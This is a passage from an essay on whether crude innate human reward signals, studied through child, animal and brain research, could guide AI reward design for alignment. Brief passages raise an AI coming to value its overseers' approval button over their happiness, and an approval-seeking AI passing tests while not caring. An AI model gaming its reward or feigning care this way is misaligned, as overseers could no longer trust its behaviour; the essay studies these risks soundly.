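| Decider gets less | 1 for the decider, 4 for the other child | Nothing for either |
| Decider gets more | 4 for the decider, 1 for the other child | Nothing for either |

A child who rejects unequal divisions more often than equal ones is giving something up to avoid inequality. In all seven societies, children came to do this when they got the smaller share, by age 4 to 6 in Canada and the United States and by about 10 in Mexico. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to do it when they got the larger share, and they did so several years later.

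A child who rejects one treat to stop another child from having four is not being kind. Blake and colleagues suggest that such children may be applying an early idea of fairness to themselves, or may be protecting their standing against a rival. Some of the same researchers had earlier concluded that the motive was spite. Giving up four treats because the other child has only one is a more demanding kind of fairness, but it isn't kind either, because the other child loses a treat. A child who only wanted the other to have more treats would accept every division in the table.

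Care and fairness are separate motives that can lead to opposite choices, although the argument's opening premise groups them. The dislike of getting less than others seems to be more general than the dislike of getting more. Blake and colleagues think the first probably benefits people in the long run whatever the local customs, whereas the second may need encouragement from the surrounding culture. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why Uganda was an exception, though the study could not test this. The study also included no foragers or herders, and children who accept an advantage at 12 may refuse one as adults.

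### How early helping begins

If babies favoured kindness before anyone could teach them to, this would suggest that their genes had prepared them for it. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to find such a preference in infants under a year old. They showed the infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill, a second that helped it and a third that hindered it. The infants preferred the helper.

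*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that ManyBabies4, a large replication in many laboratories, did not find the preference. The replication used videos instead of the original live puppet show, but that is not a very convincing explanation for the different result, because Hamlin had reported the same preference with videos in 2015. She also took part in the replication, so her critics did not design it alone. Even if the original result were right, it would show only that infants like helpers, and they might like them because helpers are useful to be near, so the argument is safer without this result.

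Young children's own helping is better established. Eighteen-month-olds in rural Canada, India and Peru help adults finish simple tasks, and *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* describes both prompted and unprompted helping in a small rural society. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 336 children aged 4 to 9 in Germany, Argentina, Bolivia, Namibia and two communities in Kenya. One child watched from a few metres away while another played a marble game in which two things went wrong. A container broke and spilled marbles that the player could easily pick up alone. A box also would not open, and only the watching child knew how to open it.

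The estimated chance that the watching child would help with the box ranged from 75 percent among the Kikuyu of Kenya to 88 percent among the Quechua of Bolivia. The chance of help with the spilled marbles was lower everywhere, from 45 to 76 percent. Between the ages of 4 and 9, the chance of help with the box changed little, while the chance of help with the marbles fell by 20 to 27 percentage points, so older children helped mainly when the other child needed it.

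Similar behaviour can still have different causes. Zeidler and colleagues cite research that linked toddlers' helping in Germany to empathic concern. In India, the value mothers placed on goals such as obedience predicted helping better. Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Belrose over the same question of inborn drives and upbringing. The Indian toddlers may have cared just as much, but their helping is not enough evidence of that.

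### Care or reputation

People who help may be hoping for a favour in return or protecting their reputation. Rossi and colleagues stress that the people in their videos repeatedly decided whether to help in front of others whose opinion mattered to them. They also interpret the results with the theory of reciprocal altruism, in which helping spreads because those who help receive help later. But that theory is about natural selection, so it can be true even if a man who sits up all night with a sick friend never thinks about repayment.

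Anonymous games remove some of the selfish reasons for giving. In the dictator game, Ruth decides how much money to give Daniel, who cannot repay her, punish her or tell anyone what she did. Students still give strangers 20 to 30 percent on average. However, the experimenters usually know what each player gave, and players may guess what behaviour the experimenters hope to see. Ruth might also give $2 just because giving nothing is the meanest option available, without much caring whether Daniel has the money. If the rules also let her take $5 from Daniel, she could feel decent for taking nothing and giving nothing. Her $2 in the standard game is therefore weak evidence that she wants Daniel to be better off.

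Another game shows how generosity can depend on what others do. In the public goods game, players choose how much of their money to put into a common fund, the experimenter adds 50 percent, and everyone receives an equal share of the total. With four players, each dollar that Ruth contributes becomes $1.50, and each player gets 37.5 cents of it. She loses 62.5 cents, while the other three gain $1.125 between them. Students who play once contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money on average, but when they play repeatedly with the same partners, contributions decline towards zero. If Ruth contributed because she wanted her partners to do well, she would have as much reason to contribute in the last round as in the first. The decline is easier to explain if many players cooperate only as long as others do their share.

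Reputation might also explain why some children refuse to get more than their partner. Blake and colleagues suggest that North American children, whose parents encourage independence, may worry earlier about their standing among other children and give up the extra treats to look like good partners. The marble game is somewhat harder to explain this way, because picking up marbles is an easy way to look helpful, yet older children did less of it while still helping with the box. They may have been responding to the other child's difficulty, or they may have learned that people expect help only when someone is stuck.

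Family life offers better evidence of care, although it is less controlled. A mother who gets up at three in the morning to comfort her baby has no audience, and the baby will not remember it. Few people would say she does it to secure support in her old age. Bloom, arguing that morality covers more than cooperation, asked whether people in any culture are indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one. The dead cannot return a favour, but funerals have onlookers, so custom and reputation must explain part of what mourners do, though not why people also grieve in private.

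### What is left of the premise

The premise is about nearly all adults, but the cross-cultural studies mostly count societies or requests rather than people. Curry and colleagues counted societies, and a society can praise devotion to family while many of its members feel little of it. Rossi and colleagues counted requests, so their 198 refusals and silences might have come from a few unhelpful people or been spread evenly among everyone. Neither study shows what share of people care about nobody, so the research on psychopathy matters to the argument.

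Most adults very probably care about at least one relative or friend for that person's own sake. Otherwise very different societies share rules and habits of helping, and ordinary experiences of parenthood and grief are hard to explain without such care. This is enough to establish the weakest version of the premise, that some adults care, and gives some support to the stronger version, that nearly all do. But most of the help that researchers have measured across cultures took little effort, such as passing a utensil or opening a box, so these studies do not show how much people would give up for those they love.

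The premise's claim about fairness should be narrower. Most people probably mind being treated unfairly, but it is much less clear that they mind treating others unfairly when they could get away with it. The students in the dictator games most often gave nothing, and children in four of the seven societies did not learn to refuse an advantage. A developer would most want a powerful AI to care about fairness toward others, because such an AI would usually be the one able to take more.

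## How crude the innate reward signals are

Most adults probably care about somebody, but this helps AI developers only if they could produce a reward that works as well as the human one. Belrose thought this was realistic because she considered the human reward crude.

Calling a reward crude can mean that it is short to specify or easy to fool. A developer needs a reward that is easy to find. People who make the argument often give reasons to think the human reward is short and easy to fool, then write as if they had also shown that developers could find one like it. But short things can be very hard to find. A 20-digit safe combination fits on a scrap of paper, yet a thief who tried one combination every second would need about three trillion years to try them all.

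### Short to specify

The human genome contains about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each one carries at most two bits of information:

3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

These 775 megabytes have to cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list that gave only the destination of every synapse would need:

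10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

That is about 580,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't list the wiring of an adult brain. General rules of growth and learning must supply most of the detail.

The innate reward function could still be long. A thousand-line program, at 50 characters a line, takes up 50 kilobytes, and the genome has room for more than 15,000 programs of that length. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of our DNA, but even that tenth could hold more than 1,500 of them. The genome is too small for a reward function that lists everything an adult will ever want, but it has room for one that would take a team of programmers many years to write.

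Smaller estimates come from guesses about what the circuits do. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that seems to carry out a simple instruction: if the animal is undernourished, make it hungry, reward it for getting food, reduce its fertility and growth, and dull its pain. That instruction would fit in half a dozen lines of code. Byrnes guesses that the drives related to compassion alone would take hundreds of lines. A contributor to the discussion of *The heritability of human values* put all of our inborn reward circuitry at perhaps thousands of lines, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. The two guesses are compatible, but nobody has written the code.

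The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary available for writing it. "Feel good when a friend is happy" is short in English because English has a word for friends. On Turner's account, the genome has no equivalent and can specify rewards only in terms of signals that arrive in predictable places, such as light on the retina. A rule that had to identify friends by sight, sound and smell alone might be longer than one that could use the concept. The genome's lack of access to such concepts, which led Turner to expect simple machinery, therefore does not by itself make the reward rule short.

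Turner has also become less confident that the genome lacks this access. In October 2024 he raised his probability that it can access several interesting mental events from 3 to 30 percent. His reason was gradient routing, a new method for training neural networks that steers what a network learns from chosen data into a chosen part of the network. If genes can do something similar with regions of the cortex, a concept would form in a roughly predictable place, where an inborn circuit could detect it. Turner thinks this is possible, but says it isn't clear that the genome does it.

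The brain's anatomy suggests that it has many reward signals. The essay in Asterisk describes the brain's teaching signals as far more diverse and elaborate than the rewards used to train today's AI. It cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found the same concentration of cell types in the steering part of the mouse brain as Chen and Macosko's later review, though the two are not independent because Chen worked on both. Even fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Byrnes's theory, as the essay presents it, involves perhaps hundreds to thousands of different teaching signals in the human brain.

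These numbers are compatible with compassion taking a few hundred lines of code. Many cell types in the hypothalamus help control thirst, body temperature or the release of hormones, and a developer who wants a kind AI doesn't need those. But the lines for compassion can be hard to find inside a much longer program, especially when nobody has labelled either.

A child's surroundings may also help simple innate rewards produce prosocial behaviour. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, the alignment researcher Seth Herd agreed that the genetic basis of prosocial behaviour probably takes little DNA. He thought it was complex in another way, because it evolved to work in the very particular environment of ordinary human experience. A rule can be short if it relies on a newborn being surrounded by relatives. An AI in training has no such surroundings unless developers provide them, so the same rule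 might produce quite different behaviour.

### Easy to fool

Newborn babies are interested in things that only roughly resemble a face. In a 1991 experiment, Mark Johnson and colleagues slowly moved a head-shaped board to one side in front of babies who were at most a little over an hour old. The babies turned further to follow the board when it showed a simple drawing of a face than when it showed the same features jumbled. Later experiments found that newborns also prefer other patterns with more elements in the upper half, including some that no adult would take for a face. This rough cue is good enough because most things near a newborn that match it are faces.

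The experiment measured where babies look, and a baby may look at something without finding it rewarding. A behaviour present at birth also may not come straight from the genes. Researchers considered pecking in newly hatched chicks a clear case of instinct until the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Still, a newborn has had no chance to learn what faces look like, so some inborn bias towards face-like patterns seems likely.

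People also cannot see one another's genes, so they need another way to tell who their close relatives are. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that the brain uses two cues to recognise siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a new baby. A younger child was not there to see this with an older sibling, but can rely on how long they live together during childhood. In the study, several hundred people answered questions about their siblings, including how many favours they did for them, whether they would give them a kidney and how disgusting they would find sex with them.

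Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, those who had lived with the sibling longer reported more willingness to help and more disgust at the thought of sex with the sibling. Among people who had seen this care, the number of years made little difference. The study relied on self-reports, and living together might increase affection in many ways unrelated to detecting kin. But ordinary familiarity does not easily explain why the same years also predict sexual disgust, or why both links are so much weaker among people who saw their mother care for the sibling as a baby.

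Living together is a cue to kinship that can easily mislead. In parts of Taiwan, some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her with their son so that the two could later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. They were not related, but many seem to have felt like brother and sister because they had grown up together.

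A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warblers feed it until it is several times their size. To find out why they bring a single chick so much food, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998) put a blackbird or thrush chick of similar size in a warbler's nest. The warblers fed it less than they would have fed a cuckoo, but they brought more when the experimenters played recordings of a begging cuckoo beside the nest. The parents respond to the cuckoo's call, which is so fast that one chick sounds like a whole brood.

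By evolution's standard, the warblers are fooled, because they raise another bird's chick and lose their own. So are a couple who adopt a child, since the child doesn't carry their genes. But the couple usually know this, want the child to do well and aren't mistaken about anything they care about. A developer would be pleased with that outcome. Belrose says that human rewards are easy to trick, but how much this matters depends on who is tricked and what happens as a result. Parental feeling for an adopted child is still care, and a reward that sometimes misses its evolutionary target may do no harm.

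In other cases a misfire could be serious. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people innately recognise other people by cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. If an AI responded to similar cues too readily, it might care enough about teddy bears to spend resources on them that people needed. If it responded too rarely, it might care about people as little as most people care about bacteria. A human parent who becomes too fond of a teddy bear does little damage, but the same error could do great harm in a system that makes decisions for millions of people.

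### A switch for parental care in mice

Biologists have found some of the brain cells that control parental behaviour in mice. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while mothers, fathers and most virgin females look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) looked for cells that were active while mice cared for pups, and found them in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Many of these cells produce galanin, a small molecule that neurons use for signalling, which let the researchers target them genetically.

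When Wu and colleagues killed the galanin neurons, both males and females became much worse at caring for pups. They also gave these neurons a light-sensitive protein in virgin males, so that light from a thin fibre in the brain would activate the cells. With the light on, males that would normally attack pups groomed them instead. The males also became less aggressive towards other males, so the cells affect more than the treatment of pups.

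The males' behaviour depends heavily on a single kind of cue. Mice detect many social chemicals with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose. In the same study, virgin males without a working vomeronasal organ cared for pups instead of attacking them. A male mouse therefore has the circuitry for looking after pups before he becomes a father, but certain smells ordinarily prevent him from using it.

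Later experiments identified what different parts of the system do. Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) found that different groups of galanin neurons send signals to different brain areas. Activating the connections to one area of the midbrain increased grooming, while activating those to another, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups. Anita Autry and colleagues (2021) found a separate group of hypothalamic neurons that promotes attacks. Silencing these neurons made males less likely to attack pups, and activating them in females disrupted parental care. In 2023, Rachida Ammari, Kohl and colleagues showed that pregnancy hormones remodel the galanin neurons. Females whose galanin neurons could not respond to those hormones largely failed to become more parental.

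These experiments support the idea that a small, inherited mechanism can have a large effect on how one animal treats another, but they are weaker evidence about rewards. A circuit can make a mouse groom a pup by reflex, without making grooming pleasant. Kohl's barrier experiment is more relevant to rewards, because a mouse that climbs a wall to reach a pup seems to want something on the other side. A recent study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, described in the Asterisk essay, is also more relevant. It identified hypothalamic circuits that help make isolation unpleasant for mice, so that they seek company and interact more when reunited. Neither study shows that a mouse wants its companion to fare well.

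The mouse results also give reason to doubt that any reward system of roughly the right kind will produce kindness. A virgin male and a father have the same genes and much the same brain, but the virgin usually kills pups and the father keeps them warm. Differences in hormones, smells and recent experience are enough to reverse the behaviour. If small changes to a working system can do this, a developer's approximation of one might also produce harm instead of care.

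### Easy to find

Byrnes complained that the simplicity of human drives is no help while nobody knows what they are. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's essay, replied that if researchers can experiment on minds and inspect an AI's internals, simple drives should take less theory and less trial and error to reproduce in an AI than complex ones would.

This is a reasonable reply, but how much a rule's shortness helps depends on how its parts work together. A reward function with only 40 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to respond to voices, has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible versions. If each correct choice makes the AI a little kinder whatever the other choices are, researchers can test them one at a time and finish after 40 comparisons. If nothing improves until all 40 are correct, they will need to try about half a trillion versions on average, even though the rule is just as short.

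The work on mice gives some support to Sotala's position, because researchers have been able to study grooming, the motivation to reach pups and aggression separately. But progress was slow, even though they could examine the animals' brains directly. Scientists knew in the 1970s that damage to the medial preoptic area disrupts maternal behaviour in rats, and it took about 40 more years to identify the galanin neurons. They could also tell at once whether an experiment had worked, because they could see whether a mouse attacked the pup. Testing a reward for an AI is harder, because an AI that merely wants approval could behave the same way during the test as one that cares about people.

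Byrnes, who has spent years looking for the human rewards, suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people get an innate reward for thinking that a friend feels good, and that the same reward with its sign reversed makes them enjoy an enemy's suffering. He would leave the reversed version out of an AI. If he is right, the rule is short, and compassion and cruelty differ only in the sign of the reward, so a very small mistake in copying it could be disastrous. He still calls the question of what code would produce good motives unsolved. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes human social instincts as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist, but says that the general principle behind them remains to be found.

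The success of the human reward system is very weak evidence of how often a simple reward chosen by a programmer would succeed, because the human system came from an extremely long process of trial and error. Mammals have been caring for their young for roughly 200 million years, and in every generation natural selection tested slightly different reward systems over whole lifetimes. Parents whose rewards led them to neglect their babies left fewer descendants. We see only the reward systems that survived this process, and we cannot count the ones that failed.

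Evolution also tested rewards by their results. Selection acted on how animals behaved in real families and real dangers, so it didn't require predicting how a reward would shape a brain. A developer could partly copy this method by training many small AI systems with different rewards and keeping the ones that behave best. Turner has pointed out that evolution had many tries but was "dumb", whereas people can plan ahead but may get few tries with very capable AI. People can also choose what to select for. Evolution selected for descendants, and kindness spread only where it helped to produce them, so selecting for kindness itself might produce it sooner. This would still require a reliable way to measure kindness, and the better an AI understands the test, the less reliable its score becomes.

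In one version of the argument, if people become caring even though their rewards are easy to fool, perhaps the details of the reward don't matter much, and a developer could pick almost any reasonable one without having to search for it. This is the most useful conclusion that could follow from the rewards being easy to fool, but it depends on why people are not corrupted by rewards that they could fool.

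### Why people mostly keep their attachments

A father could, in principle, satisfy his innate rewards without looking after his daughter. Suppose someone offers him a pill that will make him feel certain that she is safe and happy, on condition that he never sees her again. Most fathers would refuse. In Turner's account, this is because past rewards have taught the father to care about his daughter, and he judges the pill by what he cares about now, so he rejects it because it would do nothing for her. Similarly, a mathematician would probably turn down a drug that made her feel she had proved a famous conjecture, because she wants to actually prove it.

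If this is right, a reward that is easy to fool can still produce lasting care, as long as the care forms before the learner discovers how to fool the reward. A less encouraging possibility is that people keep their attachments partly because they have never had a good enough way to replace them. Nobody can buy the father's pill, and most ways of getting pleasure directly are expensive, illegal or short-lived.

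Addictive drugs are the nearest thing to a test. Using a national survey of Americans from the early 1990s, James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler estimated that about 32 percent of people who had ever used tobacco had become dependent on it at some point. The figure was about 23 percent for heroin, 17 percent for cocaine and 15 percent for alcohol. Most people who tried these drugs did not become dependent, which fits Turner's account. But a reward system that fails for nearly a quarter of the people who try heroin is not very secure. These figures also leave out everyone who never tried the drug, and many of them stayed away because they knew what it might do to their families. They were using foresight to protect what they cared about, but they could do so only because others had already found out the danger.

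In the comments on Byrnes's essay, AI researcher Sam Marks wrote that addiction looks like people forming drives around intervening directly on their own reward circuitry. He worried about an AI that knows its overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. If the button press and the happiness always occurred together in training, the AI might come to value either one, and Marks did not think the human comparison gave much reason to expect it to value the happiness.

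Animal experiments suggest that the strength of an attachment can depend on timing. Mattson and colleagues (2001) let mother rats choose between a chamber they associated with their pups and one they associated with cocaine. About a week after giving birth, the mothers tended to prefer the pups' chamber. By about 16 days, when the pups were becoming more independent, they tended to prefer the cocaine chamber. The early preference shows that an attachment can compete with a powerful drug. The mothers' hormones and their pups' needs also changed over those days, so the later preference doesn't show that cocaine weakened the attachment.

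A human case comes close to the father's pill. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who could adjust the current in an electrode placed in her brain to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic pleasure. At its worst, she used the device all day and neglected her family and her own hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. A single case of a woman who was ill and in pain can't show how most people would behave. But her pleas for limits suggest that she still cared about the life she was neglecting, even though that care didn't control what she did. Her family would have noticed mainly the neglect.

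## How a crude signal could produce care for a particular person

The woman with the electrode seems to have gone on caring about her family, although her genes could not have specified who they would be. Researchers have proposed several ways a crude inborn signal might lead someone to care about a particular person. They disagree mainly about whether ordinary learning from rewards like food and comfort is enough, or whether evolution had to add a signal for other people's feelings.

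### Rewards that arrive in someone's company

In their shard theory, Turner and Pope propose that credit assignment gradually builds up many separate influences on behaviour, called shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. A baby who has enjoyed juice might first learn to reach for a pouch in front of it, and later to turn around for one it remembers seeing. Other shards form around other rewards, such as being held, and they compete to shape the baby's plans.

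*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, applies this to a friend's smile. Suppose Anna, a coworker, smiles at one of Lucy's jokes, and Lucy's brain releases reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to tell the joke and to sit with Anna at lunch. After hundreds of lunches, thoughts of Anna influence many of Lucy's decisions, including whether to move to another city. Lucy's genome had to supply only a reward for something like a smile, and she learned to connect that reward with Anna through experience.

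Shard theory gives a good explanation of why people love particular individuals. Lucy feels nothing special for an equally funny colleague on another floor, because that colleague wasn't there when the rewards came. The evidence on siblings also fits, since people seem to develop family feeling for whoever they grew up with, related or not. But attachment isn't necessarily care. The man who loves his noodle shop wants it to stay open, but not for the shop's own sake. Lucy could be so fond of Anna's company that she hopes Anna won't get a better job elsewhere. The rewards strengthened thoughts about lunch, jokes and Anna's smile, but perhaps not thoughts about her welfare.

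The example also assumes that a friend's smile is rewarding. If people respond to smiles from birth, evolution has already supplied a social reward, and shard theory explains only how that reward became linked to Anna. If Lucy learned to enjoy smiles because smiling people fed and comforted her as a child, she might stop enjoying them once she no longer needs those people.

Byrnes thinks that kindness learned only through dependence would not last once the dependence ended. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that people keep learning throughout life, so a desire lasts only if rewards continue to support it. He gave driving as an example in the comments on his earlier essay *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, but he had not come to feel that it was bad in itself, and he began driving without a second thought once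 he was old enough. If he had been kind to his parents only because he depended on them, he should have dropped that habit just as easily when he began to support himself.

One commenter replied that being nice to people remains useful in almost every environment, so adults have little reason to unlearn it. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that even selfish people rarely gain by hurting anyone where theft is illegal and people earn their living by working for others. Most of them learn this, he said, but they come to see hurting others as morally wrong and not just unwise, so they don't betray each other as soon as circumstances change. He suspected that people moralise such useful rules because others have more trust in someone who thinks stealing is wrong than in someone who thinks it is unwise.

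Byrnes answered that people don't moralise useful habits in general. Wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are usually good ideas, but nobody thinks it is immoral to wear tight shoes, and a reader would readily give up the bookmark if a book were too fragile to hold one. Barnett replied that he hadn't meant every useful habit, and suggested that people moralise the ones they are taught to see in moral terms. That seems true, but it doesn't explain why children accept the teaching. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive to be liked and admired, so Barnett's account may need a social reward after all.

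### Predicting another's pain from one's own

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, thinks that a basic form of empathy needs no social reward, as he explains in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). On his account, the brain has only a few kinds of inborn reward but can meet an enormous number of situations, so it has to learn from past situations to predict how rewarding a new one will be. It also needs these predictions to plan, because it has to judge events that haven't happened yet. The predictor works from the patterns of cortical activity that represent each situation.

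Suppose Lucy has burned her hand on hot pans several times. Her brain now predicts a bad outcome from any pattern that represents a burnt hand. When Anna burns her hand, Lucy's cortex represents the event with many of the concepts it uses for her own burns, such as hot metal and damaged skin. The pattern is similar enough that her brain again predicts a bad outcome, so Lucy dislikes what has happened even though it does her no harm. Millidge sees this as a mistake in generalisation that even a brain with purely selfish innate rewards would make.

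Lucy's brain could avoid the mistake by keeping entirely separate concepts for her own burns and for other people's, but Millidge estimates that this would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. He gives the same explanation for mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. He thinks they simply represent the action, whoever is doing it.

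Millidge distinguishes caring about someone's pain from understanding it. Other people are an important part of the world, so any good enough learner will learn to model what they think and feel. AIXI, the ideal rational agent from the early work on diamonds, would understand people's feelings extremely well and use that to exploit them. Because it could also look up the exact reward of any situation it imagined, it would never need a learned predictor and would never make the mistake that leads Lucy to care about Anna's hand.

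If the account is right, people should feel the most empathy for those who most resemble them. Millidge cites large studies in which people felt less empathy for species more distantly related to humans. However, an evolved drive to favour relatives and allies could produce a similar pattern, so the studies don't support his explanation over that one.

The mistake could also produce something other than care. One commenter pointed out that watching Millidge enjoy chocolate might make you want chocolate for yourself rather than for him, and if there were only one bar, you would compete for it. Similarly, seeing Anna's burn might only make Lucy careful with the pan.

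Byrnes's main objection is that the brain would soon correct the mistake. If Lucy's brain predicts a reward when she sees someone else eat chocolate, the prediction turns out wrong because she tastes none herself, and learning adjusts it. He compares this to tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who likes tofu may have good feelings about feta on first seeing it, but those feelings stop mattering with the first bite, or earlier if someone explains that it isn't tofu. No adult likes feta because they like tofu, and in Byrnes's view "me being hugged" and "someone else being hugged" are at least as easy to tell apart. He allows that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged.

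### A toy calculation

A small calculation can illustrate the dispute. The numbers are invented, and the model is far simpler than any brain. Suppose Lucy's brain predicts how good or bad an event will be for her using two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*:

predicted value = *a* × (distress present) + *b* × (it is mine)

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. Both weights start at zero. When Lucy hurts herself, both terms are 1 and the reward is −1. After each event, the weight of every term that was 1 changes by a quarter of the prediction error, which is the actual reward minus the predicted reward.

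First injury: prediction 0, gap −1, so *a* = *b* = −0.25

Second injury: prediction −0.5, gap −0.5, so *a* = *b* = −0.375

After many injuries: prediction −1, gap 0, with *a* = *b* = −0.5

Lucy's brain has split the negative prediction equally between "distress present" and "it is mine", because in her experience they have always occurred together. When Anna gets hurt, distress is present but isn't Lucy's, so the prediction is just *a*, or −0.5. This is Millidge's basic empathy, which Lucy's brain learned entirely from her own pain.

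But Anna's injury doesn't hurt Lucy. The actual reward is 0, the gap is +0.5, and *a* rises to −0.375. After ten such events it is about −0.03. Lucy's brain now underestimates how bad her own injuries are, so the next few injuries push both weights down again. If she keeps experiencing both kinds of event, learning settles at the only values that predict both correctly, *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, which leaves her with no empathy.

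If Lucy instead has an innate penalty of −0.3 whenever someone else is in distress, *a* settles at −0.3 and *b* at −0.7, so the total for her own pain is still −1.

| Lucy's experience | *a* | *b* | Prediction for her own pain | Prediction for another's distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own pain | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both, with no penalty for another's distress | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
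| Both, with an innate penalty of −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |

The calculation suggests that resemblance between people can start empathy but can't sustain it. Empathy lasts only if a real reward or penalty supports it, or if something stops the brain from correcting its mistake. The innate penalty meets the first condition, but the model is too simple to show some alternatives.

One possibility is that the predictor doesn't receive information about whose distress it is. If *b* didn't exist and a fifth of the distress Lucy encountered were her own, *a* would stay near the average reward, −0.2. Her empathy would then last, but she would underestimate the harm of her own injuries fivefold, which would be dangerous. Byrnes considered whether the brain hides this information from its predictor, but was sceptical because it seemed difficult to implement.

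Brains may also learn less from mistakes that do little harm. Byrnes notes that when a movement in the corner of your eye has a 2 percent chance of being a punch, it makes sense to tense your stomach every time, since dozens of false alarms do less harm than one serious injury. He therefore expects the brain to learn only weakly from false alarms, which could help explain why adults still wince when they see someone else punched. But this doesn't explain why people rearrange their lives to look after a sick friend. A commenter on Millidge's essay drew a similar distinction, arguing that a flinch might survive because it does little harm, whereas learning would remove anything that substantially changed an animal's plans.

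Other people's distress can also make Lucy's own life worse. If Anna is unpleasant to work with whenever she is upset, and this lowers Lucy's reward by 0.1 on average, then *a* will settle at −0.1 without any innate penalty. That would be self-interest, however, and it would fade after Anna changed jobs.

Millidge accepted part of the objection, agreeing that people often lose empathy with experience and become less sensitive to strong emotions after seeing them many times. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, other circuits may receive the predictor's signal and add a real reward or penalty, depending on whether the other person is a friend. This view comes close to Byrnes's, since both involve an inborn mechanism that uses the resemblance between one's own feelings and other people's. Byrnes asked how such a circuit could recognise a friend. The toy model has the same gap, because it assumes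 that an inborn penalty can detect another person's distress.

### Shared responses to pain

Even if learning tends to remove this kind of empathy, a brain-imaging study suggests that adults keep some of it. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. Sometimes the woman received a painful shock to her hand, and sometimes she saw a signal that her partner was receiving one. Both events activated the front part of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, regions involved in how unpleasant pain feels. Areas that register the pain's location on the body responded only to the woman's own shocks. In the shared regions, women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires responded more strongly to their partner's pain.

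But each point in a brain scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two events can activate the same region through different cells. Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) studied finer patterns of activity while people either felt painful heat or looked at pictures of injured hands and feet. The pattern that predicted how much heat pain people were feeling did no better than chance at predicting their response to the pictures, and vice versa. Adults may therefore represent their own and other people's pain quite differently, as Byrnes would expect.

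Experiments that change people's own pain give better evidence of a link between feeling pain and empathizing with someone else's. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a fake painkiller. Those whose pain it relieved also reported less empathy for another person receiving shocks. A drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids reversed both effects. This suggests the two responses share some mechanism, although the volunteers' expectations might have affected both reports.

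People who have never felt pain offer another test of Millidge's account. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied patients born insensitive to pain. When the patients watched videos of injuries with the victims' reactions hidden, they rated the pain lower than other people did and were less upset by it. But they recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did. Personal experience of pain therefore seems to help when there are few other cues, but people can recognise someone's pain without it. The patients may have generalised from other kinds of distress they had felt, such as fear and disappointment.

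Maria Carrillo and colleagues (2019) recorded individual neurons in rats and found some in the anterior cingulate cortex that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it watched another rat receive shocks. When the researchers silenced this region, the watching rats froze less, but they still froze normally at a sound they had learned to fear. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that gave the same amount of food, one of which also shocked a neighbouring rat. The rats used their preferred lever less once it caused shocks, and rats that had experienced pain themselves changed more. Silencing the anterior cingulate reduced the effect.

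These results fit Millidge's idea quite well, since past pain made the rats more sensitive to another's pain. Millidge writes that rats won't pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat, but Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found wide differences between rats, and the avoidance disappeared when the harmful lever gave three times as much food as the other. A rat may also dislike a neighbour's squeals without caring how the neighbour feels. Byrnes raises a similar possibility about experiments in which rats free a trapped companion or choose the maze arm that benefits another rat, where they may simply find the sound of a happy squeak rewarding.

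Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, suggested in 2022 why people in particular might share responses in this way. He thought it plausible that people model others using the same machinery they use to model themselves. This shortcut would be efficient because other people's brains are much like our own. The thought of someone else's pain would then already be in a form that could trigger one's own response to pain, so evolution would have needed only a small change to produce empathy. Soares saw this as a reason not to expect the same in AI, since the shortcut depends on the two minds being alike.

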